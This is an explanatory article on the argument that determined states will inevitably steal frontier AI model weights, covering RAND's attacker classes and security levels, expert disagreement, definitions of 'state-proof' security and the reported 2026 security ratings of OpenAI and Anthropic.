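# The Argument That Determined States Will Inevitably Steal Frontier AI Weights

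## Model weights, state attackers and how protection is rated

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine what it can do. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Some security experts, AI researchers and advocates of open release argue that this secrecy cannot last against a government that wants the weights badly enough. They reason, roughly, that the weights are valuable enough to justify an intelligence service's greatest effort, that a company cannot close every way in, and that a state can keep trying until one attempt works. They also argue that companies will not build adequate defences in time and that nothing, including fear of retaliation, will deter the state.

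### What the weights are and what they cost

A large language model converts text into lists of numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights start out random. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of an existing text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these steps, and further training that shapes how the model behaves towards users, the developer stores the weights as files. Anyone who has those files and enough chips can run the model without the developer.

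The files are very large. Developers of closed models seldom publish how large their models are, but Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gives an idea of the scale. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and ranked third on Artificial Analysis's tests, behind one closed model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Its weights fill 5.6 terabytes (trillion bytes) at two bytes per weight, a common format, and 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per weight.

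The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time, are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplies much of the vocabulary of this debate, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, and the computing used to train a frontier model has been growing roughly fivefold a year. Figures for a single training run also exclude much of what a developer spends. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which put the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million but excluded all earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated the company's total spending on hardware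 at well over $500 million.

### What a thief gains

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) asked Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, what a thief would gain. Nevo began with cost. A thief skips the computing, data collection and research behind the weights, worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and then pays less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words) to run the model, at 2024 prices. According to RAND, the thief still needs chips and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, which an expert might infer from the weights.

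Chips matter more than the half-cent figure suggests. To run a model at a useful speed, an operator loads its weights into the memory of specialised processors. A common one, the Nvidia H200, holds 141 gigabytes, so one running copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about forty of them at two bytes per weight, or ten after heavy compression, plus some more for working memory. A capable state can presumably obtain that many, but serving a whole economy would take far more. Even a model's lawful owner can run short. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Stolen weights are therefore probably most useful for work that needs few copies, such as weapons research or planning cyberattacks, and rather less useful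 for competing in the market.

Most of a developer's safeguards no longer work once someone else holds the weights. OpenAI, for example, can monitor its customers' requests and close their accounts, but it cannot monitor or recall a copy running in someone else's data centre. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove that training by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. Nevo cites the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama model as an episode that taught the field how poorly such guardrails hold up. That leak did not require espionage, because Meta was giving the weights to nearly anyone who asked.

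Stolen weights become outdated as the developer builds newer models. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world in July 2026, but by late November People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) described its successor, K3.1 Pro, as the largest. Rodriguez asked whether this limits the value of a theft, and Nevo replied that it depends on the purpose. Obsolescence matters to a state that wants to keep up economically, though a theft might still put it years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A better model a few months later makes no difference to someone who wants to do one terrible thing that the stolen model makes possible. Nevo's first point has held up less well than the second, because a Chinese model ranks third worldwide and "years" therefore looks too high for China, at least compared with models that American companies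 have released.

### What else a spy could take

An intruder at an AI company may be after something other than weights. Customer data, such as conversations and documents, can be valuable to an intelligence service, but it does not include the model itself. Model outputs can be collected without a break-in. Any customer can save a model's answers and use them for distillation, which means training another model to copy its abilities. RAND still includes distillation in its list of attacks because it covers the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, not only the removal of a file.

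The most troublesome distinction is between weights and algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods a company uses to train and run its models. Stolen weights work immediately. A stolen method, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, provides the ability to build models and can improve every later generation, but only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training. A state that had obtained this technique before publication would not have gained a model, but it would have had a way to improve every language model it trained from then on.

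Methods are also much harder to guard than weights. They exist in code, internal documents, meetings and the heads of employees, and some are simple enough to pass on in conversation, whereas nobody can memorise several terabytes of weights. The claim that states will obtain "AI secrets" is therefore far easier to defend than the claim that they will obtain weights, and a case of stolen secrets is weak evidence that weights will be stolen. The two do overlap, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods used to produce them.

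### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, based on what a single operation has available. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Who typically falls into it | Upper limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority attacks | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
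| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have far less money and far more access |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, state resources |
| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, state resources built up over decades |

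The argument about determined states concerns OC5, RAND's class for top-priority state operations. It covers operations up to roughly the capability of 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion for that operation alone. Their expertise in hacking, recruiting human sources and physical operations is years ahead of the public state of the art. They use infrastructure and access that their state has developed over decades. They can also use powers that only a state has, such as legal cover for crimes and the interception of communications networks.

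OC classes rate individual operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and Nevo described these in an interview as their day-to-day work, in which quantity matters more than quality. OC5 operations are rare even for them. An attempt to steal a developer's weights could therefore be OC4 or OC5, depending on how high a priority the weights are among everything the government wants to steal.

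RAND names no country in the definitions. People discussing threats to American developers usually have China in mind, then Russia, and sometimes North Korea. Public figures on these states' resources are poor. RAND cites testimony in which the director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. If the North Korean figure is right and covers a single year, one OC5 operation at its full budget would cost more than the country spends on all its cyber operations in a year, so North Korea could attempt very few of them. The United States also has the means (its agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011), but that is mainly a concern for developers in other countries.

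### From expert opinion to security levels

To estimate what each class of attacker could do, RAND interviewed 32 experts: fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in security; six government specialists in information security; six people from the security industry; four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers; and two specialists in insider threats. RAND then listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and had experts score how feasible each was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It sent provisional scores back for comment and held workshops where the experts could debate them in person. The published scores are a "center of mass" of opinion and not true averages, because some experts gave ranges or only remarks, and most commented on a minority of the attacks. RAND disregarded an expert's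 opinion that an attack was infeasible if documented cases contradicted it.

These scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic protection. An attack also counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when many steps remain before any are stolen. The scores therefore should not be read as odds of theft.

RAND used the scores to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the attacker class of the same number. It generally introduced each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the corresponding attack, then adjusted the lists through several more rounds of consultation. SL1 amounts to using ordinary commercial products and cloud services, and SL2 to applying the industry's best practice without gaps. At SL3, the company restricts who can access the weights, requires those people to use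 software that hinders copying, and runs an insider-threat programme. At SL4, it no longer trusts software alone and uses hardware to limit how fast data can flow out. SL5, which RAND judged unattainable in 2024, requires storing the weights on a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of defence, compared with two at SL3.

RAND describes its higher security levels more cautiously. It says a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop, while one at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". SL5 therefore does not guarantee protection against the attackers it was designed for.

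The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They had little evidence to settle the question, because defenders see tens of thousands of amateur and opportunistic attacks every year and know what works against them, but see very few from the top class of attacker. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The upper levels of both scales therefore rest on informed judgement and little measurement, and RAND itself offers the levels as a rough tool for calibration, not as a complete standard or a test that a company can pass. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable'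 to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3, short of the levels that should stop states.

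## What "inevitable" can mean

People who predict that states will steal frontier weights usually do so in a sentence or two and leave out most of the reasoning. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The weights are worth a top-priority effort by a state.
2. There are more ways in than a developer can close.
3. States can repeat their attempts over people, copies, years and developers, and one success is enough.
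4. Developers will not build and adopt the defences that would change this in time.
5. Neither easier routes to the same abilities nor fear of the consequences will hold states back.

The conclusion is that a determined state will get the weights.

Premises 1 and 5 are about whether a state will try to steal weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, largely assumes that one will. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects American developers to face "the full force of foreign espionage" as the race towards human-level AI intensifies. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, is less sure. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, a thief gains little by stealing a model when one nearly as good is free. But Banerjee also imagines an unreleased model that makes its developer's AI research five times faster, which a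 lagging country could steal and use to leap ahead. So premise 1 could be true of the models a company keeps for itself but not of most models it sells. Banerjee also points out that a theft would damage a state's diplomatic relations if the world learned of it, which gives the state a good reason not to publish stolen weights but less reason to avoid stealing them in secret.

The other three premises are about whether an attempt would succeed. For premise 2, RAND lists many attacks and argues that different kinds can work as independent paths to the weights, so excellent protection against hackers does not make up for weak protection against bribery, and one forgotten copy on a less secure machine can defeat all the other protections. For premise 3, RAND notes that its feasibility scores are for a single operation and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.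 This assumes that defenders do not learn much in the meantime. Banerjee raises the possibility that developers would tighten security so much after one theft that attackers have only "one chance", but would not be surprised if they had many. For premise 4, Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will spend less on security than would be best for society, because they bear only a fraction of the harm that a compromise of their systems could do.

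### A strong claim and a weak claim

"A determined state will get the weights" can mean two things. The strong claim is that no developer can keep frontier weights from a determined top-tier state, no matter what the developer does. The weak claim is that at least one determined state will probably obtain some frontier weights, given the protection that developers have or are likely to adopt.

The five premises support only the weak claim. Premise 4 is a forecast of what companies will do, and strong defences might work even if companies never build them. To support the strong claim, premise 4 would have to become something like "no defence that anyone could build would change this", which is much harder to establish. The strong claim also does not imply the weak one. It is about what would happen if a determined state tried to steal the weights, so it could be true even if no state thought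 they were worth the trouble.

The word "determined" can also make the strong claim impossible to test. If a state fails, a defender of the claim can always reply that the state was not determined enough. Specifying the level of effort in advance avoids this problem, as RAND does when it caps the staff, time and budget of a top-priority state operation.

In 2025, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave the pessimists the half-joking name "security doomers". In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he defines a security doomer as someone who thinks that nobody can protect AI systems from theft by sophisticated state attackers, or at least that doing so would slow AI research too much to be worth it. The first view is close to the strong claim, while people who hold the second accept that protection might work.

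Brundage acknowledges that a company could not accept a security measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a rival, because leading developers are at most a few months ahead of their closest competitors. Some measures might even destroy the advantage they were meant to protect. For instance, requiring everyone at a frontier American company to hold a security clearance would exclude many of the non-citizens it depends on.

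People who think theft cannot be prevented and people who think prevention costs too much would be persuaded by different evidence. Cheaper security tools, or a government willing to pay for them, would answer the objection about cost but not the one about possibility. The belief about cost can also be self-fulfilling. If every developer decides that strong protection is not worth having, the weights will be easy to steal, and the resulting theft will be very weak evidence about whether anyone could have prevented it.

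Brundage rejects both halves as applied to weights, though he suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much. But he writes that the level of security that companies think they can afford will not stop sophisticated states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he expects very soon. He therefore accepts something like the weak claim, at least for companies acting alone, and rejects the strong one.

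### Four statements that do not imply one another

Arguments about theft often slide between four statements: perfect security is impossible, developers are vulnerable now, theft is likely, and theft cannot be prevented.

Almost everyone accepts that perfect security is impossible, but that does not mean theft cannot be prevented. A vault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing over its working life is imperfect, yet its contents will almost certainly stay safe during that time. A defender only has to make theft unlikely or expensive enough that a sensible attacker does something else. Brundage's own target is a system that would cost much more to steal from than to recreate.

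There is fairly good evidence that developers are vulnerable now. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says the same report placed both companies below SL3. On either account, they could not reliably stop a skilled state attacker.

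But a rating like this applies only to the time it was made. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, put both companies at about SL2 at the end of 2024, partly because Dean assumed that around 1,000 of their employees could interact with the weights in their daily work. Dean expected American developers to reach SL3 in 2026, which is roughly what happened if the later ratings are right. This rise of about one level in two years shows that nobody can infer what developers will be able to do in 2029 from how vulnerable they are today, though it doesn't show that companies will reach SL5, since each level is much harder than the one before. Vulnerability alone also doesn't make theft likely, because some state has to want the weights enough to try.

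Dean's anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops help separate "likely" from "unpreventable". There was a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Respondents also agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5, and there was some agreement that this would take top-priority help and more than six months. As a group, they apparently thought theft likely and strong protection very hard, but not hopeless. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most, so their view of its likelihood may be somewhat too high, but that would not affect the distinction between likely and unpreventable.

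If no developer can prevent theft by a determined state, then perfect security is impossible and every developer is vulnerable now. The reverse does not follow, but people are tempted to infer it because the evidence is mostly about imperfect security and present vulnerability.

### Filling in the blanks

We can check a prediction of theft only if it specifies which state will steal the weights, how much effort it will make, whose weights it will get, by when, and whether they will still be valuable at that point. A prediction that China will obtain some American developer's weights by 2035 is much more likely to come true than a prediction that North Korea will obtain Anthropic's by next summer, though people could call either outcome "inevitable".

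Whether a prediction of theft comes true can depend on its date alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a preliminary standard meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and activate it within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that developers must plan years ahead. If the standard succeeds, a state that could steal a company's weights in 2027 could fail against the same company in 2030.

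An exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, shows how much depends on the "effort" blank. *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a post from late 2024, discussed what developers should do once AI makes AI research ten times faster. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented that the post said too little about security. He wrote that developers would want "state proof" protection for their weights by that stage and were not on track to have it.

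The commenter jbash, who had worked in what jbash calls the formal security world, replied that fully state-proof security is "not a thing". Greenblatt dropped the word "fully" and defined "state-proof" to mean that even a top-priority Chinese effort ("e.g. top 3 priority") would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. He thought this corresponded roughly to RAND's SL5.

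jbash took "top 3 priority" to mean one of the three highest priorities of the entire Chinese state, level with the state's own survival and above taking Taiwan. Against that, jbash wrote, no measures would give 80% protection for two years, "short of just not creating the target". jbash doubted that RAND's measures would work even if only the spies gave the theft such priority, and added that RAND had left out a whole set of standard spying techniques, without naming them.

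Greenblatt then explained that he had meant one of the three most prioritised cyberattacks of the year, and quoted RAND's definition of a top-priority operation. This would take much less effort, but jbash still did not think it reasonable to expect to protect "a file that's in use" for two years against such an operation. jbash's answer did soften, from a flat denial to a judgement about what one can reasonably expect.

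Much of jbash's objection depends on the weights being "in use". A developer could keep a file on a disk that it never connects to anything, but a working model has to receive requests and send answers. Thiergart and colleagues would put the processors that run the model on a network with no outside connections, for training, research and the company's internal work. This might suit Greenblatt, whose concern was AI that speeds up a developer's own research. jbash expected no company to accept such isolation, and described years of telling clients that only one measure would give the assurance they wanted, hearing that they would not adopt it, and then watching most of them install something deeply inadequate and treat it as equivalent.

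When another reader asked for a better strategy, jbash leaned towards preparing for the damage after a theft. For AI companies, jbash argued, security strong enough to work, if it exists, would "basically shut them down", and the lead would pass to whichever developer did without it. jbash therefore holds both halves of Brundage's doomer position, that companies will refuse the necessary measures and that the measures would fail anyway. The first prediction rests on experience of companies refusing such measures, and the second on jbash's general judgement of what spies can do. Greenblatt did not give evidence that 80 to 90% is achievable either. He wanted that level of protection and expected "a huge scramble" to get it. He also thought that developers might soon afterwards face a larger theft effort than any before, and that SL5 would not be enough to withstand it.

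Dean defines SL5 for weights differently from Greenblatt, and the difference is larger than it looks.

| Definition | Attacker | Period | What counts as protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL5 | Top-priority state operations | None given | A plausible claim to stop most of them |
| Greenblatt's "state-proof" | A top-priority Chinese operation | Two years | An 80 to 90% chance that the operation fails |
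| Dean's SL5 for weights | A top-priority state operation | A theft that takes under two months | A 95% chance that the defence holds |

Dean's 95% applies to a much shorter period than the other figures, so it is less demanding than it seems. If a developer only just met Dean's standard, and a state could make an attempt every two months with an independent 5% chance of success each time, the developer would have about a 54% chance of getting through two years without a theft. By Greenblatt's definition, that developer would not be close to state-proof. Two people who agree about the facts could therefore disagree about whether a company has reached SL5 because they define it differently.

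### Three hard cases

Whether a stolen model counts as frontier should be judged on the day the thief has a working copy. If a state manages in December 2026 to copy a model that led the field in December 2024, the theft should not count in favor of the strong or the weak claim, since both are about frontier weights. Aschenbrenner's attitude to old models is "who cares if GPT-4 weights are stolen", and for a state that wants to compete economically he is probably right, since it can download something better. Nevo's point about dangerous uses, that a better model elsewhere does not make the stolen one harmless, matters only if the old model can do something that no freely available model can.

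Neither Greenblatt's definition nor Dean's follows this rule exactly. If a state needs 23 months to steal a particular model, protection has failed by Greenblatt's definition, even if the developer has replaced that model several times. Dean's definition is too narrow, because it excludes a theft that takes ten weeks, even though the weights might still be the best in the world.

A partial copy is harder to judge because the share of the file a thief obtains is a poor guide to what the thief has gained. Brundage mentions that developers have sometimes designed their APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software sends requests to a model, so badly that an outsider could extract parts of the weights. A thief with one layer of a model has learned something about how the developer built it, but cannot run it. Three quarters of the full-size file could be almost useless if the missing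 quarter contains layers that every calculation has to pass through. A heavily compressed copy, however, is much smaller than the original and may work nearly as well. For algorithmic secrets, Dean sets a threshold by size, counting it as a failure if more than one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month leaks. For weights, a better test is whether the thief can run the model at close to its original ability.

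The third case is theft by an ally. If a friendly country's intelligence service copied an American developer's weights, the weak claim would be true as worded, since at least one determined state would have obtained some frontier weights. Most people who make the claim would not feel vindicated, because they are worried about China. But China could try to steal the ally's copy, which might be less well protected. An ally short of money might also sell its copy. Banerjee guesses that some countries would pay $100 million or more for a stolen frontier model, though he doubts that the weights have much financial value.

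The developer's own government is an even more awkward case. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, and it warns that weights will be much harder for companies to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. A government that can legally enter the building or order the company to hand over a copy may not need to steal the weights. Anyone who predicts that "a state" will get the weights should therefore name the state and say whether a copy obtained by legal order would count.

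## Who says theft cannot be stopped, and who disagrees

The plainest statements of the strong claim come anonymously from some of RAND's experts, who thought that no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND does not say how many held that view, or how many held the opposite view that SL3 would keep out every attacker. It thanks 18 experts by name, including Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House, and Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, but it does not match names to opinions. It also warns that not all of them support all of its conclusions. Nobody can therefore cite any of them as a believer in the strong claim.

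If the optimists are right, a company at SL3 is already safe from every intelligence service, but if the pessimists are right, no amount of spending beyond SL3 will keep out a state that makes stealing the company's weights a top priority.

### Why agreement fell as the attacker grew stronger

Experts disagree partly because defenders rarely see the best attackers' operations, so there is little evidence about them. The methods also change. RAND's experts gave fairly similar answers about ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code on a company's machines, stealing passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. Their answers varied widely on break-ins, bribery, tampering with suppliers and side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secret data from a machine's timing, power use or radio emissions. They also disagreed about whether some attackers have a large stock of zero-days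 (unknown software flaws) to use whenever they need one.

These are mostly methods that academics seldom study and only a few attackers use. Of 38 kinds of attack, RAND identified eight that are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. It adds that even some senior security experts have not heard of certain tools or assume they cannot work. An expert who has never come across a method will probably rate it as unlikely, while a former intelligence officer who has used it will rate it much higher. The officer may not be free to explain why, so in-person workshops cannot fully resolve the disagreement.

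On issues that cut across the classes, most of the experts thought it was very uncertain whether attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers, were feasible. They also generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

The experts also disagreed about the defences, partly because of the damage some would do to productivity, collaboration and company culture. The most damaging measures at SL4 and SL5 were the most controversial. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people authorised to access them, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also argued heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which some considered extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, and others considered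 useless and very harmful.

This makes the pessimists' position harder to interpret. "No system would stop them" could be the strong claim that spies would defeat even a perfectly run SL5 facility, or it could mean only that no company would ever run one properly. RAND's summary does not distinguish between the two, and some of the experts may not have either.

RAND writes that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", by which it means that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not, in 2024, protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It therefore recommends taking the weights off the internet, except for the copies that serve customers, and developing products that nobody yet sells, such as a machine-learning version of a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without releasing it. RAND says it left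 out any measure that would need novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. So it apparently thinks SL5 is achievable with measures known to be feasible, though some of the work could take years and would probably need help from national security agencies.

That is much weaker than saying that theft cannot be stopped. Nevo went on to call for a "sprint" towards SL5, which suggests a belief that it could work. However, the exception for copies that serve customers is a real weakness, and jbash raised a similar doubt on LessWrong about protecting a file in use.

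### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported the SL3 ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources for the ratings were anonymous, but two former White House officials commented under their own names.

Brianna Rosen, who served on the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the paper that neither was fully at SL3. Faisal quotes her as calling this "well below what you need to protect against a highly capable nation-state actor" such as China. Rosen said that "we have been warning about this for years" and that the industry must urgently strengthen its defences. Neuberger, who had by then left government, complained that the companies' spending on security did not match what they say about the risks of AI. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require it. Both women are describing present weakness,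 and Neuberger's demand would make little sense if she believed that no amount of security could keep a state out.

Anthropic disputed the characterisation, saying RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), says the assessments were conducted at the two companies. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, though the wording may just be loose. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

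If Anthropic is right about access, the objection has some force. Outsiders cannot see many of the measures that define RAND's levels. They can learn something from published policies and former employees, but would struggle to find out whether the software staff use to access the weights prevents copying, or whether anyone reads the alerts when it fails. They could rate a company too low because they missed a good defence, or too high because they missed a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. An outside rating can probably show that a company is nowhere near SL5. It is much less reliable on whether the company is at SL3 or just below it, but that distinction hardly matters to the argument about states.

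### Anthropic on its own defences

Anthropic had already conceded most of the point four months earlier, in a 186-page risk report published on 14 August 2026 with an appendix on the security of its weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly left out of scope sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day chains (several previously unknown flaws used one after another). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

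Anthropic calls this set of protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. This is a standard from its own policy, separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. SL3 is supposed to be likely to stop insiders, whereas Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 covers. If "sophisticated" includes anyone in RAND's third class of attacker, Anthropic's own statement implies that it falls a little short of SL3, much as Rosen said. If it includes only employees whom a foreign state has recruited and trained, the exclusion could still be compatible with SL3.

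"Out of scope" means that Anthropic does not claim to be able to stop a state, not that a state would succeed. The exclusion also protects the company, since a state's theft of the weights with novel zero-days would not show that Anthropic had broken its promises.

The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can flow out, two-person approval for access to the weights, hardware security keys, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but removed the caveats from the public version, along with any sign of which controls they applied to. This is sensible, because the caveats would help a thief, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the controls work.

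Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, and its reasons are some of the best in print for the pessimistic side:

- New computing capacity keeps coming online at different providers, some with more mature security than others, so the attack surface grows.
- The abilities of AI models are improving faster than defences are maturing, and capable attackers benefit.
- Other ways of getting at a model's abilities are closing. Stricter checks on customers and better protection against distillation make it more expensive to obtain unrestricted use of a model by other means, so stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive.

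The first reason is the strongest, because developers are clearly adding computing capacity wherever they can get it. The second is a forecast that could be wrong if AI helps defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. The third implies that some of Anthropic's own safeguards give a state more reason to steal the weights, which is a little uncomfortable for the company. All three make the weak claim more likely, but none shows that a developer willing to pay for much stronger protection would fail to prevent theft.

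Anthropic does not act as if theft by determined states is inevitable. Its policy calls for "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers before its models reach a threshold for automating AI research. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes the plan and complains that protection of the weights is "still stuck at ASL-3". A company that funds research on stopping these attackers' top-priority operations presumably thinks the research has some chance of success, though it may not finish in time.

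### Former insiders and outside investigators

Aschenbrenner made the best-known public accusation in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He wrote that the leading American labs treated security as an afterthought and were "basically handing the key secrets for AGI to the CCP on a silver platter". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) He predicted that unless the labs changed course, they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

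That period ended in mid-2026, and the prediction is hard to score because a well-run theft of secrets may leave no public trace. It also concerned algorithmic secrets. Aschenbrenner thought that weights would matter most a little later, once AI could do AI research, and he worried most about the theft of an automated researcher's weights at that moment. His remedies included data centres cut off from outside networks, strict vetting of staff and heavy government involvement. He believed that protection would take an immense effort and that the laboratories were not on track, which is the weak claim with a deadline.

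Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also spoke mainly about secrets when he discussed espionage at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said that some secrets worth $100 million amounted to a few lines of code. People often cite remarks like this in arguments about weights, though they prove very little about weights.

Gladstone AI, an American consultancy that has advised the US government on AI risks, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, in April 2025. The report draws on interviews with laboratory researchers and people with experience in intelligence and special operations. It concludes that existing AI data centres were vulnerable to model theft and to cheap sabotage that could disable a site for months, and that the large sites then under construction were likely to have the same weaknesses. It also repeats a joke by researchers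 at one laboratory, who called their employer the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything they did.

The joke shows that some employees had little confidence in their employer's security, but not that China had taken anything. The findings about buildings and equipment are more useful. A company cannot easily fix these weaknesses after construction, so the Harrises had a reason to want secure sites designed from the start. They also argued that the United States should be ready to hit back at states that attack its AI projects, so they did not expect defence to be enough by itself. Still, they were trying to persuade the government to build something it could protect.

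Jeffrey Ladish helped build Anthropic's security programme and later founded Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. In 2022 he and Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, published *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They expected states to attack developers of advanced AI, considered good protection very difficult, and encouraged more people to pursue careers in security. Like Aschenbrenner and Gladstone, they wanted developers to start early because good protection takes a long time to build.

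People who speak under their own names usually say that developers are vulnerable now and should do much more about it. The stronger claim, that theft cannot be stopped, comes mostly from RAND's unnamed pessimists, online arguments such as jbash's, and some advocates of open release, for whom it removes a reason to keep weights secret.

### Weighing the testimony

Neuberger and Rosen held senior government posts, and some of RAND's interviewees worked for the government, so some of these people probably know things they cannot publish. Readers can reasonably give extra weight to their judgement of how capable foreign spies are, since so many state attacks never become public.

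Classified knowledge is less helpful for judging whether defence could ever work. An official who has seen an intelligence service break into dozens of companies may still not know how it would fare against an SL5 facility, because no AI developer has built one. The most relevant secret evidence would come from the government's own best-protected systems, including failed attempts to breach them. But RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Those breaches are a good reason not to be complacent, though keeping files from leaking out of a large agency is a somewhat different problem from protecting one enormous file that very few people need to copy.

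Over time, new evidence can also push overconfident optimists out of the debate more easily than overconfident pessimists. Documented cases can refute an expert who thinks that an attack is infeasible, and RAND rightly set such opinions aside. But no documented case could refute the claim that a top-priority operation would get through any defence, because a failed operation may stay secret and a believer can always say that the next one would have worked.

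Several participants in this debate have a stake in how serious the threat appears. People who advise on security get more work when developers feel threatened. AI companies want customers and regulators to trust them, but they can also benefit from alarm about foreign theft, which strengthens their requests for government protection and for restrictions on Chinese competitors. Aschenbrenner had complained to OpenAI's board about the company's security before it dismissed him in 2024, though OpenAI denied that the complaint was the reason. His dispute with the company means he was not a neutral witness, but it does not make his account false.

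Anthropic's admission that it cannot stop a state is probably the most valuable single piece of testimony about the present, because a company that sells its models to banks and governments gains little by announcing this. Its claim that no other developer can stop a state is weaker evidence, since Anthropic does not have full access to its competitors' systems and the comparison makes its own position look better.

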